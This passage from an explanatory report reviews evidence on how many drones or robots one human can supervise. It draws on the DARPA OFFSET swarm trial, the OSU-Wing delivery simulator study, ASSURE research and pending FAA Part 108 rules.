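All these tasks also kept people's attention on the robots. Hunt's participants knew that a drone would vanish in every clip, and the 100 clips in the first study lasted less than 12 minutes in total. An operator who supervises drones for hours may see very few failures and be looking elsewhere when one occurs. Unnoticed problems could then add up to minutes of waiting, as in the MIT experiment with four aircraft, so an alert could save far more than a third of a second.

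Hunt and colleagues expect real operators to spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems than watching. An operator may learn at once from an alert that a drone is missing, but someone still has to decide whether to search for it, which drone should take over its work and whether the rest of the flock is in danger.

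## Large fleets in field trials and drone delivery

In most of the control experiments, one operator handled at most 16 vehicles. Since then, one person has directed a swarm of about 100 robots in a field trial, and pilots in a simulator have each supervised as many as 96 delivery drones. In both cases the machines did nearly all the routine work themselves, so the operator's job was very different from placing waypoints for twelve rescue robots.

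### One commander and about 100 robots

In OFFSET, a programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), teams built swarms of small robots to search city blocks. The last field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm. Both had helped to develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week.

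The swarm combined wheeled robots with small drones. They had to find and respond to coded tags that stood for clues, hostile fighters and explosives. The commander could not see the real vehicles and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town.

Before each mission, the team prepared a plan with several phases. The commander could start a phase with one command, sending dozens of vehicles to survey different buildings. The commander could also order an unplanned survey of a particular building, and the software would pick suitable vehicles nearby. Each vehicle then found its own route. Drones flew home by themselves when they finished a task or when a simulated enemy disabled them.

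The commander also didn't have to search camera pictures, which was half of the job in the Pittsburgh experiments. The vehicles read the tags and put icons on the map. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. Adams and colleagues expect that checking uncertain detections would increase a commander's workload.

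The figure of 100 robots counts every vehicle that took part at some point in a mission, which is more than the number moving at any one time. In a two-hour mission on 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so they spent part of the mission on the ground. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles working at once, but all of them were simulated.

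### From heartbeats to a workload score

The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. The researchers divided workload into five parts: thinking, listening, speaking, physical effort and looking. Neural networks estimated the first four from the sensor readings, and software combined all five every five seconds:

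workload score = 100 × (measured parts + average values for missing parts) / 70.4

A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and a score of 25 or less as underload.

The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers had no data for the visual part of the workload score. They used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft, and this value stayed the same whether the commander had 26 vehicles or more than 100. Having more vehicles to watch is the most obvious way a larger swarm could add to workload, so the score may have missed much of the effect of swarm size.

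Other errors could have raised the score. Adams and colleagues think stress inflated their estimates of physical effort by making the heart beat faster. The noise meter failed much of the time and several shifts had no speech data, so the researchers also had to fill in some of those values. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the sensor-based score.

Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 were in the overload range, or 3.1 percent. None were in the underload range.

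### What the commander was doing when overloaded

Official visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the 16 November mission, when the team wanted as many vehicles in action as possible. During that time, 16 percent of the scores were in the overload range. The figure fell to 5 percent after the visitors left, even though the team then added 30 simulated vehicles.

Launching so many vehicles together had caused a traffic jam. Vehicles usually clear such jams themselves, and the commander normally waits. With visitors watching, the commander stepped in early and gave extra orders. The day's highest score, 70, came seven minutes into the mission, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck over the launch area and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been disabled.

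The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The mobile network linking the vehicles kept failing, and the system was not working properly as the commander tried to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. About half an hour later, with more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, the commander's score stayed mostly in the normal range.

In interviews, both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles for a task added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose. On some missions, it assigned real drones to an order meant only for simulated ones, which could have endangered people in the launch area. The commander then had to pick out the simulated drones one by one. Conversations with teammates also added to the workload, especially when someone alternated between asking for information and asking for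 new orders.

Adams and colleagues therefore link overload to what the commander had to do at the time, rather than to the number of robots. But they did not vary that number in a controlled experiment, and their results by shift are mixed. The table compares seven shifts, using vehicle numbers from the briefings before each mission.

| Shift | Commander | Vehicles | Scores in the overload range (calculated) |
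|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | First | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 13 November | First | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | Second | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | Second | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 12 November | Second | 55 real, 25 simulated | 3.3% |
| 16 November | Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |

The first commander was overloaded about ten times as often with 26 vehicles as with 80. For the second commander, overload rose steadily with the size of the swarm. The visitors explain only part of that rise, because overload on 16 November was still 4.7 percent after they had left. The exercise shows that a small swarm can overload a commander and that a large one doesn't always do so, but swarm size may still have some effect.

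Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions despite these periods of overload. The researchers measured workload, stress and fatigue rather than mission scores, and did not compare the swarm with a smaller one on the same mission. The exercise is therefore good evidence that one trained person can run a swarm of this size, but it can't show whether 100 vehicles achieved more than 50 would have.

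### Supervising 76 delivery drones

The *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* came closer to a controlled test of how the number of drones affects pilots' performance. Researchers at Oregon State University worked with Wing, a drone delivery company, to study six of its certified pilots in its simulator. The pilots supervised simulated deliveries over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth, with more drones and launch sites than in their usual work.

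The drones took orders, flew and delivered without help. The pilot watched the drones on one screen and surrounding air traffic on another, and checked the weather. If a crewed aircraft came too close or the weather turned bad, the pilot could pause the whole operation, which stopped new departures. Pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but this is very rare and the researchers left it out of the study.

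Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions of six ten-minute periods. Three periods were routine. In the others, one or two crewed aircraft approached, or the weather became unsafe. Every session had the same number of these events, however many drones were flying. This comes close to isolating the effect of fleet size, which the earlier experiments did not do because adding vehicles usually added events.

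In the first session, three pilots had ten launch sites and the other three had 24, but both groups had about the same number of drones in the air. All six pilots then had 24 sites and many more drones.

| Measure | 10 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload score from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
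| Workload from pilots' own ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Share of eye fixations on the air traffic display | 44% | 45% | 54% |
| Share of eye fixations on the drone display | 25% | 21% | 19% |

This time the researchers could use eye trackers, so the workload score included a measured visual component. The score hardly changed between the three conditions and never reached the overload threshold of 60. When one crewed aircraft approached, the score rose slightly, by about the same amount with few drones or many. When two approached, the larger fleet produced a statistically significant but very small increase in workload.

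Pilots with 24 launch sites averaged 344 clicks, questions and other interactions in an hour, compared with 181 for those with ten. However, different pilots used each layout, and individual totals ranged from 83 to 548, so one or two very active people could account for the difference.

The eye-tracking results suggest why the number of drones mattered so little. With more drones in the air, the pilots spent a smaller share of their fixations on the drone display and a larger share on the air traffic. Their main task was to make a single decision about whether it was safe for the operation to continue, whatever the size of the fleet, and they did this without following 76 drones one by one.

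The awareness questions were also about the operation as a whole, not individual drones. Researchers asked pilots which nearby aircraft was behaving most erratically and whether they expected to change the system's status in the next few minutes. In the mixed-reality study, pilots answered questions about their drones' status, and their scores dropped sharply between five drones and ten. Wing's pilots might have had the same difficulty, but the questions they were asked would not have revealed it.

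Most of the wrong answers came after the weather changed. In the first session, about two minutes after the weather update, four of the six pilots had not paused the operation, and after more than five minutes, three still hadn't. The update changed a few lines of text on the screen, and the pilots evidently overlooked it. They did better in the second session, probably because they knew what to expect. In this test, an unannounced change in the weather was a bigger problem than adding 45 drones.

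### No effect found, or no effect?

The evaluation found no overall difference in workload, but a small study can easily miss one, so this does not justify its claim that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. To show that the number of drones has no important effect, the researchers would have to choose the largest difference that could be ignored, say five points on the workload scale, and show that the true difference is very probably smaller. They reported only the usual tests for a difference.

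A more serious weakness is that every pilot had the larger fleet second, so practice could have hidden an increase in workload. The results show signs of practice. In the first session, the average score in the routine periods fell from about 33 at the start to 25 near the end, and several pilots said they had felt busier at first because they didn't know what was coming. In the second session, the score fell only from 31 to 28. The larger fleet therefore looks slightly easier in the first routine periods and slightly harder in the last, but both differences are small relative to the normal variation in the scores.

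Pilots in the first week had an average of 90 drones in the air, while those in the second week had 62, an unplanned difference that the researchers could not explain. Workload was similar in both weeks. This comparison avoids the problem of practice, but it includes only three pilots from each week.

A large effect still seems unlikely, since the average score with the larger fleet was less than half the overload threshold. For pilots whose main job is to watch the airspace and decide when to pause, going from about 30 drones to about 76 probably made little difference to workload in an hour-long session. Wing has a commercial interest in larger fleets, so a test by researchers with no link to a delivery company would be valuable.

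### Research for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded ASSURE, a group of universities, to study how many drones one person can supervise. The project's final report, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (A26, 2022), reviewed about 100 papers, most on simulations with 2 to 20 vehicles. Most participants had no drone pilot's certificate or other aviation experience. Many studies measured accuracy, but very few counted lost aircraft, collisions or airspace violations. None of the papers described a field study of missions like the ones companies plan to fly.

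ASSURE then developed two scenarios. In one, a person in a comfortable control room supervises up to 100 identical drones that deliver packages independently. The researchers listed 38 unexpected events that could disrupt the deliveries and ten possible distractions. In the other, a person supervises up to 11 drones of different types that start controlled fires along a ridge, in difficult terrain and weather. These drones must coordinate, so the operator's effort could grow faster than the number of drones. The researchers chose both fleet sizes for the scenarios and did not measure them as limits.

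The project had planned to test people in a simulator, but in 2021 it dropped that part and expanded its computer modelling instead. The Wing evaluation later showed how far such models can be from measurements. Its researchers used ideas from A26 to predict a pilot's workload from monitoring *n* drones:

workload = *a* × (1 + 0.5 × ln *n*)

Here *a* is the workload from one drone and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that people scan a crowded display efficiently, so each extra drone adds less work than the one before. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the result by only 17 percent, compared with 153 percent if every drone added the same amount. The full model predicted average scores of 78 and 92, well into the overload range, while the sensors gave about 29. The researchers blame this gap on the limits of the modelling software and the lack of good models for this kind of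 work. The formula may still be right about how slowly workload grows.

Julie Adams of Oregon State University is the first author of the swarm study, the ASSURE report and the Wing evaluation, so they are less independent than they may seem. She told the Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the swarm results are a first step towards the data that large delivery fleets would need, not a final solution.

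### What the rules allow

The main US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, forbid one person from flying several aircraft at once, according to ASSURE. The FAA can waive this ban. Badgi notes that most commercial operators also need an individual waiver to fly a drone beyond the pilot's view. Companies that carry goods for payment can obtain an air carrier certificate under separate rules, Part 135. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven certified drone operators.

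A proposed set of rules, Part 108, would make routine flights beyond the pilot's view easier. Each company would have an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and staff training (Autonomy Global, *White Paper Part 108 NPRM*, 2025). A "flight coordinator" would oversee the aircraft in flight. Pilot Institute's *part 108 explained* compares this role to that of a traditional pilot, except that one coordinator could monitor several drones at once.

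These rules are not yet in force. On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent the final version to the White House office that reviews new regulations (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under federal review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The number of drones a pilot is permitted to fly doesn't measure how many the pilot can handle. A regulator may allow ten because the company has good backup systems, or refuse 20 because nobody has tested them. Current practice is also weak evidence of what people can do. The Flytrex pilot watches up to ten drones at busy times, which shows that the company considers ten workable, but not how often a pilot with ten drones misses a problem or whether the same pilot could supervise 30. Software settings can be misleading too. In the Wing evaluation, the simulator's limit for the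 larger fleet was 200 drones per pilot, but no pilot had more than 96 in the air at once.

### Why these fleets can be so large

Delivery drones fly separate routes and rarely need individual help. If each of 76 drones needed its pilot for two minutes once every ten hours of flight, the pilot would spend about 25 percent of the time helping them. If each drone instead needed a new waypoint every two minutes, and each waypoint took the pilot ten seconds, 12 drones would take up all of the pilot's time.

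Group commands also save the operator's time. For example, after a Wing pilot pauses departures, drones already in the air finish their deliveries and fly back, so the number in flight falls without further commands.

Automatic responses to trouble save the operator more work. When the simulated enemy disabled an OFFSET ground robot, the robot drove itself to a "medic" if the swarm had located one, whereas a stuck robot in the Pittsburgh experiments had to wait for the operator.

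Much of the remaining work goes to other people. In the OFFSET exercise, some team members changed batteries, some watched for safety hazards and another ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, which describes another OFFSET swarm, lists five roles, including an engineer who looks after the health of the swarm. In that team, the "swarm commander" set the objectives and a separate operator worked the controls. Wing's pilots normally talk to staff at the launch sites, a kind of work that the OFFSET commanders had found tiring, but they did not have to do so in the evaluation.

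A ratio of one person to 100 vehicles counts only the person giving orders. If the swarm needed ten other people to keep it running, the organisation would have about nine vehicles per person. That may still be worthwhile, since changing a battery takes less training than commanding a swarm, but the saving in staff would be much smaller than the ratio implies.

### When many vehicles need help at once

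An operator can easily supervise 76 drones as long as their problems are rare and unrelated, but the size of the fleet can matter a great deal when a storm, network failure or software fault affects every drone at once. If each of the 76 drones then needed a separate 30-second decision, the operator would need 38 minutes, and the average drone would wait about 19 minutes. OFFSET's drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a full battery. With four drones, the last one would wait only a minute and a half.

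Automatic landing or return greatly reduces this danger. If 95 percent of the drones got home safely by themselves, the pilot would have to handle only about four, which would take two minutes. This calculation assumes that the automatic response still works during the event that caused the emergency and that the drones have room to land. In OFFSET, the launch area became congested when many vehicles used it at once.

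Several protections failed together during the windy mission on 17 November. Almost as soon as the commander started the plan, drones of one older model began to fall, probably because the gusts tilted them beyond their limits. At the same time, the commander's display had stopped receiving the vehicles' positions. Teammates were asking for the drones to come home, but the commander could not send the group command until the connection was working again, about six minutes after the mission had started.

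On other occasions, the position data were at least 30 seconds old. The team kept giving orders, which one commander described as "flying blind". When the network needed a restart, the team also had to restart every vehicle, even those that were working normally.

In such an emergency, five supervisors could work through the 76 decisions in about eight minutes if they could divide up the drones immediately. But sharing a fleet also creates work. In the last OFFSET mission, the two commanders shared control of the swarm, each responsible for half of the area. One felt that this lowered the workload, and the sensors recorded no overload for that commander. The other, who had no sensors, felt busier because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused events near the boundary.

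The Wing evaluation did not test an emergency of this kind. Its drones never failed, its crewed aircraft were not supposed to require a pause, and responding to bad weather took a single command. A harder test would disable a large part of the fleet at once, have the automatic response fail for a few drones, and measure how long the pilot took to find those drones.
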